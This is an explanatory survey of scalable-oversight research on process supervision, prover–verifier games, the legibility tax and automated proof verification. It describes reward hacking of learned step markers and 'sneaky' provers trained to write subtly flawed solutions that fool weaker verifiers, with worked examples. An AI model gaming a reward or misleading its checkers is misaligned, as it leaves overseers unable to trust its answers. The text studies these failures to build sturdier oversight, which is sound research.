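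These figures aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because OpenAI counts any change an author makes in response to a comment, and Zhong and colleagues combined tools from several companies. A low adoption rate doesn't prove that the suggestions were wrong, since busy developers may ignore correct ones, but a correct critique is of little use for oversight if nobody acts on it.

### Marking the steps instead of the result

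A model's critiques direct the judge to particular parts of an answer. In *process supervision*, the judge marks every step of a solution, or a model trained on people's marks does this instead. The alternative, *outcome supervision*, rewards only the final result.

Ought made two general arguments for process supervision in 2022. The first was that the results of many important decisions, such as how to design a transit system, come too late to learn from. Someone deciding whether to take iron supplements, for example, has to rely on a literature review, and she trusts it if the reviewer looked for the right studies, weighed them sensibly and combined them correctly. The second argument, about safety, was that a system rewarded for good results may learn to corrupt the way people measure them, whereas one rewarded for steps that make sense in advance gains nothing from doing so. Ought admitted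 that training for the final result would almost always do better on any single measure of performance, and expected this to tempt developers away from supervising the process.

In the first thorough test, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained one model on its own solutions that reached the right answer and another on step-by-step solutions written by people. The two models gave wrong final answers about equally often, in 23.5% and 22.3% of cases respectively. But when the final answer was right, the first model had made a mistake in its reasoning 19.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the second.

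In one problem, Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time, and the model must work out how many masks he uses in two days. The model trained on outcomes correctly answered 12, but its reasoning was that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day". Checking only the final answer would give this solution full credit.

The reasoning figures are uncertain. Depending on whether one rater or both had to find a mistake, the first rate could be from 7.9% to 31.7% and the second from 4.8% to 18.0%. Uesato and colleagues also found that outcome supervision could teach more about reasoning than one might expect. A reward model trained only to predict whether the final answer would be right agreed with people's marks for individual steps 85% of the time, more often than it agreed with its own training labels (77%). Training the solver with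 this reward model, rather than directly on final answers, reduced reasoning errors from 12.4% to 5.5%. They suspected that this was peculiar to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. By contrast, an assistant may get higher satisfaction ratings by manipulating its users.

OpenAI then tried process supervision with far more marks and harder problems. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had people mark about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. A reward model learned to estimate the probability *p* that each step was correct, and scored a solution of *n* steps by multiplying the estimates:

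score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A single bad step is enough to give a whole solution a low score. A ten-step solution with 98% for every step scores 82%, but if one step drops to 10%, the score falls to 8%.

For each of 500 test problems, a model based on GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions, and the reward model trained on marked steps picked the one it scored highest. Its choice was correct for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had trained on different solutions, so the researchers ran a second comparison in which smaller models trained on identical solutions, marked by the large step-marking model instead of people. Step marking again gave better results. Lightman and colleagues think Uesato and colleagues saw no clear difference in final answers because the earlier study had too few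 marked steps. Lightman and colleagues called their own result a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better.

This was strong evidence that step marks help in choosing between solutions, but the conditions were favourable. The people marking the steps knew the correct final answer, which people supervising a model more capable than they are would not. The researchers also never trained the solver to earn high marks, so it could not learn what the marker would overlook.

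### What step marking requires of an answer

A judge can mark steps only if the answer has them, so Lightman and colleagues began by training the solver to put each step on its own line. Under their marking rules, a step got a negative mark if its calculations weren't easy to verify, so even a correct step could fail by doing too much at once. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends step marking beyond mathematics, similarly counts a step as bad if it takes extensive effort to verify.

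Process supervision is usually described as a change in how people give feedback, but these marking rules also change what counts as a good answer. A solver trained on the marks would score higher by writing short steps that the marker could follow. The rules therefore already favored checkable answers a year before Kirchner and colleagues made checkability the aim of training.

Some errors don't belong to any one step. One part of the shop owner's program might date refunds by the original sale and another by the day of payment. Either convention is reasonable alone, so someone marking the parts separately could pass both. McAleese and colleagues note the same limit in their critic, since a complex bug can be spread over many lines and hard to explain by pointing to one.

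### Why final-answer rewards now dominate

Despite Lightman and colleagues' results, published methods for training *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, now mostly reward final answers. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated to cover R1), the reasoning stages used simple rules that checked, for example, whether an answer matched the known solution or a program ran correctly. Only a later stage used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety.

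DeepSeek had tried step marking early in the project but dropped it. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, lists the reasons. Outside neatly structured problems, the developers found it hard to define a step or judge whether one was correct. They also reported that using a model as the marker "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in which the solver learns to earn high marks without reasoning better, and that retraining the marker added work. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the same kind of failure with a learned reward for helpfulness.

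*VeriGate* (2026) advises against using a model trained to mark reasoning steps as the main source of reward, because of the risk of reward hacking. This doesn't contradict Lightman and colleagues, who used their marker only to choose between finished solutions. Checking final answers by rule avoids the need for a learned judge, as long as someone knows the right answer or a program can test the answer given.

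Final-answer rewards also leave the reasoning unsupervised. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports that models can become more accurate without their written reasoning becoming easier to verify, and the solutions may even become harder to read. Some researchers therefore add a check on the reasoning to the reward for the answer. In *PRIME* (2026), this raised average accuracy from 37.1% to 41.7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 43.2% to 47.1% for one with 14 billion, apparently because the models no longer earned rewards for lucky guesses. However, the judge had 120 billion parameters, so a larger model was supervising smaller ones.

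Step marking and critiques have grown more alike. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that models that only score steps struggle with harder mathematics and do worse than models that write critiques. Some newer step markers, as *PRO-Step* (2026) describes, write out their reasons before giving a mark, so a person can check those reasons. Others do away with the learned marker. In *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a program checks each step against a rule declared in advance. This leaves the solver no learned judge to exploit, but it works only for steps whose requirements someone can write down as a rule.

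## How do prover–verifier games train a model to write checkable answers?

When nobody can write down a rule for checking an answer, the judge has to learn from examples what a good one looks like, and a model trained against that judge tends to find wrong answers that the judge accepts. Prover–verifier games use these wrong answers to improve the judge. A strong model, the prover, learns to write solutions that convince a weaker one, the verifier. The experimenters then train the verifier on the wrong solutions that convinced it, so the same trick is less likely to work in the next round. As fewer tricks work, the prover should increasingly have to rely on solutions in which a mistake would be easy to see.

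In the shop owner's case, the AI would have practised on many small programs with known faults, and a checker no more capable than she is would have checked its work. If the AI learned to write programs that the checker could follow, she might be able to follow the one it wrote for her.

### A game about yes-or-no questions

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) devised the game for yes-or-no questions in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. The prover sees the question and sends one message to the verifier, which is too weak to answer reliably alone. The verifier then says yes or no. It earns reward for being right, while the prover earns reward whenever the verifier says yes, even if the correct answer is no. Both therefore gain from a clear proof when the correct answer is yes, but when it is no, the prover can gain only by deceiving the verifier.

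The game is meant to produce a verifier that is both complete and sound, and whether it does depends on which player moves first. A player moves by choosing a strategy, which for a neural network means fixing the weights that determine its response to every question.

Suppose the shop owner announces her checks before a supplier writes anything. She will enter ten invoices, including a refund that straddles two tax years, and ask for the working behind each total. A supplier who wants to be paid will write whatever passes. She would end up paying for any bad program that passed, so she does best to choose checks that only a working program can pass. Game theorists call this outcome a *Stackelberg equilibrium*. The leader chooses a strategy knowing how the follower will respond, and the follower responds to it as well as it can. Anil and colleagues proved that if the verifier leads and commits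 to its strategy before the question appears, the equilibria are exactly the arrangements that are complete and sound.

If the prover leads instead, it does best by sending messages that reveal nothing about the answer. Its penalty on each question is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the verifier gives to "yes". Suppose the true answer is yes half the time. If the prover's messages reveal the truth, the verifier gives "yes" a probability of zero whenever the answer is no, and the penalty is infinite. If the messages reveal nothing, the verifier's best choice is to give "yes" a probability of 50% every time, and the penalty is 1. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of producing so much noise that people can't tell what is true.

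| Order of moves | Is every complete and sound arrangement an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier first, question revealed later | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both at once, then the question | Yes | No | The verifier ignores the prover |
| Prover, then verifier, then the question | No | No | The prover's messages carry no information |
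| Any order in which the verifier sees the question before choosing a strategy | No | No | The verifier needs no proof |

When the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, they can get stuck with useless messages that the verifier ignores, because neither gains by changing strategy alone. The last row is a quirk of the theory, since a verifier that picks its strategy for a single known question can pick "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever is right.

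### Finding the plus

Anil and colleagues tested the game on two very small tasks. In one, the prover saw a hidden bit and had 16 possible messages, one of which it could send only if the bit was 1. The verifier learned to accept only that message. They also proved that ordinary gradient training reaches this outcome when both networks learn together, whereas a prover trained as the leader learns to send only messages that carry no information.

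The other task used pictures made of 100 red and blue squares, each picture containing one plus sign. The verifier had to decide whether the plus was blue, but it could look at only part of the picture, so it relied on the prover's message to choose where to look. Training did not specify what a message should mean, but the prover learned to send the location of the plus. When the plus was red, the prover instead sent the location of the patch that looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier looked there and answered no.

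High accuracy during training would not have been good evidence that the verifier was checking anything. It might have picked up a "tell", some habit in the prover's messages that happened to accompany false claims. The researchers therefore froze the verifier and went on training the prover against it, and in a further test they searched directly for messages that would make the verifier say yes. On the picture task, it still accepted every true claim. It rejected all the retrained prover's false claims and 99% of those backed by directly optimised messages. A verifier that had trained with a prover that always cooperated accepted every false claim. (The results tables label these figures precision, but the captions call them specificity, the share of false claims rejected. Only specificity fits, since precision can't be zero when the verifier accepts all the true claims.)

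The image results come from the best of four runs, and both tasks had an obvious proof to find. The researchers also acknowledge that their search may have missed a false proof. These limitations are unlikely to account for the contrast with the cooperative verifier. That contrast shows why the prover has to be untrustworthy during training, because a verifier trained only with honest help isn't rewarded for checking it.

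Anil and colleagues compared their prover–verifier game with debate, in which Irving and colleagues had relied on a second debater to protect the judge from the first. The prover–verifier game has only one prover, so the protection has to come from the verifier's method of checking. Anil and colleagues wanted to see which methods of proof would emerge.

### Helpful and sneaky solutions

In July 2024 Kirchner and colleagues applied the game to language models and ordinary written mathematics. Their prover chooses its own answer and writes out a solution, and the verifier judges whether the solution is correct. The prover no longer has to argue for "yes", so the experimenters give it another reason to deceive by assigning the same model two roles. A prompt tells it to be either *helpful*, which means writing a correct solution that convinces the verifier, or *sneaky*, which means writing an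 incorrect solution that convinces the verifier. The sneaky prompt presents the incorrect solution as a study aid and asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer.

In the formal definition, x is a problem, π(x) is the helpful prover's solution, and v is the verifier's score, which ranges from 0 (certainly wrong) to 1 (certainly right). The function "correct" is 1 if a solution's final answer matches the ground truth and 0 otherwise.

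Completeness: for every x, correct(x, π(x)) = 1 and v(x, π(x)) = 1

Soundness: for every prover π′ in the same model family and every x, if correct(x, π′(x)) = 0, then v(x, π′(x)) = 0

Completeness here also requires the prover to solve every problem. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) object that this requirement mixes correctness into checkability, since a model can get some problems wrong and still write checkable solutions to the rest.

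By the paper's Theorem 1, the verifier and helpful prover form a verifier-first equilibrium if and only if they are complete and sound. Without these properties, one of the players could do better with a different strategy. If the verifier gave some wrong solution a score above zero, the sneaky prover would switch to that solution, and the verifier would make an error it could have avoided by choosing a better strategy at the start. If the helpful prover answered some problem incorrectly, it would earn more by switching to a correct solution, because the theorem assumes that fitting the assigned role always earns more than not fitting it.

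That proof allows the prover to be any fixed rule for turning problems into solutions, so it can always find the right answer and also the most misleading wrong one. Real language models can do neither, and their solutions to the same problem vary between attempts. The proof also allows a verifier that already knows every answer, although the game is meant for weaker verifiers. Such a verifier could judge a solution by its last line alone, so the theorem by itself gives no reason to expect readable solutions. If they appear, it is because the verifier is weak and has to learn from the text. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't match the theorem's assumptions and that training isn't guaranteed to find an equilibrium.

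Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, found a further weakness in the original version. Anil and colleagues had assumed that the prover sends a fixed message for each question and that the verifier chooses randomly among fixed rules for responding. When those restrictions are relaxed, a game can have an equilibrium that isn't a valid proof system, and a valid proof system that isn't an equilibrium. The theory is therefore better treated as a guide to setting up the game than as a guarantee about trained models.

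### One round of training

The problems were grade-school word problems with known answers, to which the researchers added 100,000 that ChatGPT had generated. Half went to the prover and half to the verifier, so that the two never trained on the same problem. Both models came from the GPT-4 family and had first trained briefly on mathematics, including solutions written by people. A round of what Kirchner and colleagues call *checkability training* has three stages:

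1. The verifier trains on right and wrong solutions to the same problem and learns to score the right ones higher. In the first round the solutions come from the original prover. Later rounds mix in solutions from every earlier round's prover, always with equal numbers right and wrong.
2. The verifier's weights stay fixed while the prover trains by reinforcement learning. Each time it meets a problem, a random choice decides whether it is helpful or sneaky.
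3. In the main runs, the round ends when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions score as high as the helpful prover's right ones. Those solutions go into the verifier's training data, and both models start again from their original weights.

The verifier thus commits before the prover in every round, as the theory requires. But it learns only from tricks that have already worked, whereas in the theory it anticipates how the prover will respond.

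### Working out the reward

OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) gives two sneaky solutions to a problem in which Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Aliya is 3. Shawna is therefore 9 and her father is 45. In round 1 the model correctly found that Shawna was 9, then wrote that five times 9 is 36. In round 3 it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, which made Shawna 15 and her father 75. The arithmetic in the round 3 solution is correct, so a reader has to go back to the question to find the error.

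The reward starts from the verifier's score for a solution, V, minus the average score for a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role. Call the result V′. Then:

- if V′ is above zero and the solution fits the role, the reward is V′;
- if V′ is above zero and the solution doesn't fit the role, the reward is −V′;
- if V′ is zero or below, the reward is −1.

The scores below are invented, but the rewards follow from the paper's formula.

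| Role | Answer | V′ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 45 (right) | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| Helpful | 75 (wrong) | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Helpful | 45 (right) | −0.2 | −1 |
| Sneaky | 75 (wrong) | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| Sneaky | 45 (right) | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Sneaky | 75 (wrong) | −0.2 | −1 |

A helpful prover loses more by writing a correct but unconvincing solution than by writing a wrong one that convinces the verifier, as long as the wrong solution's verifier score, V′, is below 1. At a V′ of 1.3, the wrong solution would earn −1.3, which is worse than the −1 for the correct one. Averaging adds to the pressure to be convincing, because a correct solution is penalized if it scores below the average. If four correct solutions score 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, their average is 1.25, so the first two earn 0.75 and 0.25 and the other two earn −1 each. Even a model that always gets the answer right has to write its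 solutions in the way the verifier finds most convincing.

This reward breaks the theorem's assumption that a solution that fits the prover's role always gets a higher reward than one that doesn't. Kirchner and colleagues chose it because it worked. They also tried a reward closer to the theory, which gave the verifier's score to any solution that fit the prover's role and a fixed penalty to any that didn't. With that reward, the sneaky prover soon learned to write wrong answers but took longer to make them convincing, and the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool.

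The researchers suspect that the helpful and sneaky provers had drifted into different styles. If helpful solutions are mostly right and sneaky ones mostly wrong, a verifier can do well by recognising the style without learning any mathematics. To test this, they trained a very small model to tell which prover had written a solution. With the theory-based reward, it could do this easily throughout training. It was also almost perfect by the end of the first round with the reward in the table, but hardly better than chance in the last. This is probably because a sneaky prover that hasn't yet found a convincing wrong solution loses less by writing a convincing right one, which keeps its writing close to the helpful prover's. The designers got around this version of the "tell" problem only by giving up part of the theory.

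### What happened to the solutions

For comparison, the researchers also trained the prover only to get correct answers, with no verifier. It became much better at solving the problems, but its explanations got much worse. Its solutions grew longer and began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training they were largely unintelligible, though they still ended in the right number. According to OpenAI, people who had 45 seconds to judge a solution made nearly twice as many mistakes when the model had been heavily trained this way as when it had been trained less. They also needed more time. The decline was worst on problems the model could not solve reliably, where readers most need to notice errors.

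With checkability training, the helpful prover became more accurate from round to round, and people judged its solutions more accurately and quickly in later rounds. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's. Its gain in accuracy was about half that from training on correct answers alone.

A small model's approval was enough to keep the prover's writing readable to people. This surprised Kirchner and colleagues, who had not asked the prover for any particular layout or rewarded it for pleasing a person. It is the most useful result in the paper, because human judgments cost much more than a small model's. By contrast, when Wen and colleagues trained models to win approval, people accepted more of the models' wrong answers. Both rewards included approval, but Kirchner and colleagues also used the correct answers and kept retraining the verifier on whatever had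 fooled it.

The verifier also became harder to fool. To measure this, the researchers trained separate provers solely to deceive it, using three different rewards, and counted the training steps each needed to succeed. The number generally rose over five rounds. A verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute withstood all three kinds of attack from the second round on, within the limit of 8,000 steps. One with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of them until the last round. The researchers note that other kinds of attack might succeed.

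The deceptions that still fooled the verifier became subtler. In an early example, Alex makes 120 glasses of lemonade and sells 60% of them. The solution rambles about the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the pressures of family life before giving a wrong answer. In a later example, Tom and Jerry have 1,150 square feet to paint, and each gallon covers 400 square feet. The solution is orderly but gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so they buy four gallons instead of three and each pays $100 instead of $75. When GPT-4 rated short portions of the sneaky solutions, the average rating improved from round to round while the worst ratings stayed poor, as one would expect if the flaws were shrinking to a single step.

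Kirchner and colleagues suggest using such solutions to train critics. McAleese and colleagues had paid people to insert bugs by hand for that purpose. But Hammond and Adam-Day warn that these games train a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, and that the skill could carry over to misleading people. In Kirchner and colleagues' version, the same network acts as both the helpful and the sneaky prover, and they think this may be why the helpful prover's accuracy dropped towards the end of each round.

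### How weak the verifier should be

The verifier in the main results had used about a thousandth as much computation in its original training as the prover. Training the pair went much the same way when that fraction was as high as about a sixtieth, but became unstable when it was a ten-thousandth. One solution to the problem about Shawna's father began with repeated statements that it would define "some useful concepts", switched from years to dollars, and concluded that he paid $385. Apparently a verifier that weak can't distinguish mathematics from text that vaguely resembles it, and the prover learned to write such text.

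When the verifier was as large as the prover, training failed in a different way. The prover became accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier did not become more robust. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier so similar to it. A verifier that can solve the problems itself probably also puts little pressure on the prover to explain its solutions. The researchers caution that they tuned the training settings for only one verifier size, so some of the failures may come from poor settings.

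If the pattern holds, a developer has to choose the verifier carefully. For the shop owner, the best verifier would be a model about as good at reading code as she is, but nobody has shown how to find one. The experiments compared models by the computation used to train them, which doesn't show where a person would fall on that scale.

### What the human studies measured

In the main study, 75 people made 15,983 judgments. They worked for at most four hours each, with no calculator, scratch paper, or feedback on their judgments. Each saw a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions, in random order, from the original model, the helpful provers of successive rounds, and two stages of the training on correct answers alone. The researchers left out four people who did no better than chance. They also left out about a third of the problems in each round because a prover's 128 attempts at them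 were all right or all wrong.

An earlier pilot was much weaker. Ten people had one minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over a month. By the last round they might have become better at the task or tired of it, and either would look like an effect of the model's training. Kirchner and colleagues call this study "potentially flawed" and list the three results that depend on it.

In the pilot, people became worse at judging sneaky solutions in later rounds. Fatigue could explain the decline, but practice can't, because it would have pushed their accuracy up. The pilot also measured how hard people found the solutions that came from training with an equally large verifier. Finally, it tested a version of the game without roles, in which the prover simply tried to score highly. This version made the verifier somewhat more robust but brought no significant change in people's accuracy.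 The comparison might have shown whether the sneaky role keeps solutions readable, but the pilot can't settle that question.

The result about helpful solutions comes from the main study, so the pilot's faults don't affect it. But the wrong solutions in the main study were the helpful prover's own mistakes, so they show only how well people catch unintended errors. Soundness depends on whether people can resist a prover trained to fool them, and the only evidence on that comes from the ten people in the pilot. OpenAI's summary and the paper's abstract present both findings without distinguishing the evidence for each.

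Most adults can solve grade-school problems in a few minutes, so these people were also not weaker than the model in the sense that matters for scalable oversight. A 45-second limit makes them worse judges, much as hiding the story did in the debate experiments, but it may not put them in the position of someone who couldn't understand the subject even after a week.

The method also needs ground truth at every stage, because the verifier learns from solutions marked right or wrong and the prover's reward depends on the same marks. Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on problems with known answers will keep writing checkable solutions to problems without them. They could not test this because they used only one set of problems, all fairly easy and with rather standard solutions. They also point out that some conclusions can't be explained at all. For example, people easily recognise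 a face but can't say how they know whose it is.

The marks also cover only the final answer, as in Uesato and colleagues' outcome supervision. If many solutions reach 45 through two mistakes that cancel out, the verifier will learn to accept them. The game discourages reasoning that the verifier rejects, so it doesn't help with errors that the verifier fails to detect.

### A consultant who writes down a proof

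Kirchner and colleagues compare their game with consultancy because their verifier also reads one solution at a time, from a prover that may be helpful or sneaky. Consultancy had done badly in most of the debate experiments. The game adds training for the judge. Its verifier learns from many solutions already marked right or wrong, whereas the people who questioned Michael and colleagues' consultants had to detect deception without such training.

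The verifier sees everything the prover sees, unlike the judges who could not read the story, and its only disadvantage is that it is less capable. This makes a positive result more relevant to the shop owner.

The researchers also compare the game to NP, since the prover writes a single message and the verifier checks it. Someone checking a sudoku already knows the rules, but in this game the verifier has to learn what counts as a valid solution, and the prover has to learn to write one. Using a single message also limits what the two can achieve. According to Hammond and Adam-Day, a game of this form reaches only NP, while debate, or one prover that answers a series of questions, reaches PSPACE. Kirchner and colleagues also expected that letting the verifier ask questions would help.

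Hammond and Adam-Day tried both arrangements on short Python programs, some with a subtle bug, using GPT-4o as the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every version of the game beat a verifier trained alone, and the versions with several exchanges did best, with a gain of around 11%. But the lone verifier improved a great deal when the researchers corrected a training fault that had made verifiers reject too much, so some of the gain had come from comparing the games with a weakened verifier. In theory, a conversation has a much larger advantage over a written proof than this experiment found.

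Obfuscated arguments had led Barnes and Christiano back from debate to a single written proof. The prover–verifier game also starts with a single written solution, so it avoids the problem of steering a long debate, but the judge has no opponent to point out a faulty step.

Prover–verifier games have mostly been used during training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that their main use has been to make outputs easier for a weaker verifier to check. It contrasts them with "self-proving" models, for which a fixed, hand-written verifier checks each answer while the model is in use. A model trained by Kirchner and colleagues' method should produce solutions that are easier to judge, but it provides no certificate that a particular solution is right.

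### The legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy that their method gives up a *legibility tax*. They cite *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022), an essay by their co-author Jan Leike, though the phrase doesn't appear there. The essay divides alignment taxes into lost performance, extra development work and delay before release. The legibility tax is a case of lost performance, which means that a more aligned model scores lower on a task than an unaligned one.

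Kim and Lee put accuracy at about 60% for the model trained for checkability and about 80% for the model trained only for correctness, which would be a gap of 20 percentage points. If OpenAI is right that the game achieved half the possible gain, the original model must have started at around 40%. Kim and Lee also found a gap when they trained much smaller models with a similar method. Those models scored 22.3% on school mathematics, compared with 57.0% for training on correctness.

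The size of the legibility tax is less certain than its existence. The prover's solution was also its chain of thought, the text in which it works the problem out, so making the solution legible may have made the problem harder to solve. Kirchner and colleagues therefore think their estimate may be too pessimistic. The estimate also compares only two end points of training. They could have stopped the training on correct answers earlier, when the model was less accurate but easier to follow, but they say they know of no principled way to choose when.

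In his essay, Leike proposes measuring lost performance by how much more computation the aligned model needs to catch up. If it has to write two solutions for each problem and keep the better one, the alignment tax is 100%. Kirchner and colleagues report only the lost accuracy, so a developer can't tell from their paper whether a few extra attempts per problem would recover it.

How much tax is tolerable depends on the use. Leike thought that even 10% might be too much for a company whose customers can easily switch to a rival, but that a system doing alignment research might be worth running at ten or even a hundred times the cost because it has no competitors. A model that loses a quarter of its correct answers would be hard to sell for writing bookkeeping software, however clear its code. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model solve the problem in whatever way works best and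 training a second to write up the solution for the reader. Kim and Lee have since tried this.

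## Can answers be made checkable without making the model less accurate?

In the ordinary prover–verifier game, a single model finds the answer and writes it up for a weaker reader, and doing both makes it somewhat less accurate. In February 2026, Kim and Lee tested Kirchner and colleagues' suggestion to split the work between two models. The *solver* trains only to get right answers, and its weights are then fixed. The *translator* rewrites the solver's solution for the verifier and must end with the same answer. For example, one model could write a shop owner's bookkeeping program in whatever way worked best, and another could rewrite it so that she could follow it.

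### One model solves, another explains

Kim and Lee call this a *decoupled prover–verifier game*. The translator tries to convince the verifier of the solver's answer when it plays the faithful role, and of a wrong answer when it plays the sneaky role. The experimenters give the sneaky translator the correct answer so that it can avoid it. The verifier trains on solutions from both roles. Kim and Lee proved that the game's verifier-first equilibria are exactly the arrangements that are complete and sound and in which the faithful translator always keeps the solver's answer. Completeness now covers only the problems that the solver gets right, so an arrangement can be complete even if the solver makes mistakes.

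When the solver is wrong, the faithful translator has to argue for a wrong answer. In the theory, it earns more reward when its argument is more convincing. In the experiments, Kim and Lee reversed the reward on these problems, so among solutions that scored above average, the more convincing ones earned less. But solutions that scored below average lost even more, so the translator still had no incentive to make the solver's mistake obvious.

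They tested the method on 1,024 school mathematics problems:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Original model, before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| The solver's solutions after rewriting | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover–verifier game | 22.3% |

Rewriting reduced the number of correct answers by about one across the whole test, and the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. That agreement is less impressive because the translator was given the solver's final answer and instructed to end with it.

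The 22.3% may also make the ordinary game look worse than it is. It comes from Kim and Lee's version of the game, which they changed to speed up training. They stopped it at the fourth round, when the sneaky prover could no longer catch up with the helpful one. The prover in that version also had to write its solution for the verifier without first working out the problem in a separate text. Kim and Lee suggest this could have been another main cause of the lost accuracy. If so, a single model that worked out the problem before writing its solution might avoid much of the legibility tax too.

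Kim and Lee ran no human study, so it is unknown whether the rewritten solutions are easier for people to check. The models were also small, with 7 billion parameters for the solver and translator and 1.5 billion for the verifier. Kim and Lee observed that solutions generally became shorter and better organised over eight rounds, but in one of their examples the final solutions omit a step needed to check the answer. The problem is to find how many books a library lends in total if it lends 42 one day and three times as many the next. The final faithful solution calculates 3 × 42 = 126 and then gives the correct answer, 168, without showing the addition of 42. The final sneaky solution has almost the same two steps but gives 126. A reader has to add 42 to 126 to tell which answer is right. One example can't show how common such omissions are, but a human study would have caught them if they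 were common.

The rewritten solution also may not show how the solver found its answer. The translator is told to keep the solver's reasoning, but its reward depends only on whether the final answers match. If the solver reached 168 through two errors that cancelled out, the translator could still write a correct derivation of 168. A reader could check that derivation to confirm that 168 is right, but she wouldn't see the solver's errors, which matter if she wants to know whether she can trust the solver on the next problem.

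Bookkeeping software would be harder to check, because a computer can easily compare two final numbers but can't easily establish that a readable program always does the same thing as an unreadable one. The shop owner would do better to discard the original program and run the rewritten one, but the translator could then introduce errors of its own.

### Letting the verifier ask questions

A written solution must include everything the verifier will need. In Hammond and Adam-Day's *neural interactive proofs*, the verifier can instead request information from the prover before accepting or rejecting a claim. Both are neural networks, and the verifier learns from labelled examples what to request.

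In one of their experiments, the verifier had to decide whether two small networks of about ten points had the same pattern of connections. It could pick a random point in one network and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. If the prover could find a good match, the two networks were probably the same. Verifiers that could question a single prover learned to recognise matching networks almost perfectly, and those too weak to solve the problem alone improved the most. Verifiers that only received a message did not improve, because they could not choose the point.

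In Anil and colleagues' 2021 game, equilibria correspond to valid proofs only under the restrictions on the players' strategies. Hammond and Adam-Day's own game restores this correspondence by scoring the players on the worst question instead of the average one. A verifier that is right on 99% of questions has a high average, but a deceptive prover may be able to fool it every time on the remaining 1%. Hammond and Adam-Day proved that, with worst-case scoring, the approximate verifier-first equilibria are exactly the valid proof systems. In such a system, the chance of rejecting a true claim and the chance of accepting a false one add up to less than 100%, whatever the prover does.

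This guarantee applies to the equilibrium, which training may not reach. The worst question is hard to find in a limited set of examples, and Hammond and Adam-Day did not use the more advanced training methods that their theory recommends. To see how close they got, they ran the trained models ten times on each program in their bug-finding test and counted the programs on which the verifier was wrong every time. There were fewer such programs in most versions of the game than when the verifier worked alone, and the fewest in a version where it questioned two separate provers. They warn that the current method doesn't guarantee safety.

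### Marking proofs without an answer key

In all of these games, the experimenter knows the right answers. A mathematical proof has no final number to compare with an answer key, and a model that reaches right answers by bad reasoning will write bad proofs. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language, using grades from a second model.

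The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists the flaws it finds and gives a mark: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal error. It learned from proofs that mathematicians had marked, earning more reward the closer its mark was to theirs. It could therefore earn reward by giving a bad proof the right mark while inventing the flaws. To prevent this, the researchers trained a *meta-verifier* to check whether each reported flaw exists and justifies the mark. With this check, the average quality of the verifier's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96 and its marks were no less accurate, although the quality score comes from the meta-verifier itself.

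The proof writer also has to mark its own work. Its reward is

reward = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

where *s* is the verifier's mark for the proof, *s′* is the writer's own mark, and *m* is the quality of the reasons it gives for that mark. If those reasons are perfect, the formula gives these rewards:

| Verifier's mark | Writer's own mark | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
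| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A writer whose proof has failed earns some reward for admitting it and none for claiming success. It earns much more if it fixes the flaws before handing in the proof. In the shop owner's original problem, by contrast, a program that reported a refund it couldn't reconcile might earn less than one that hid the failure.

As the proofs improved, mathematicians needed longer to mark them, so Shao and colleagues automated the marking. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every report of a flaw. If enough of the reports giving the lowest mark held up, the proof got that mark. If no check found a genuine flaw, it got a 1. The researchers discarded the unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human marking completely, and in spot checks its marks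 agreed well with experts' marks.

For each of the hardest contest problems, the model wrote 64 proofs, checked each one 64 times and kept revising the best until one passed every check or it had done 16 rounds of revision. Mathematicians who graded the results judged that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They gave it 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. Accuracy and checkability improved together here because the model used the problems found in its checks to fix its proofs.

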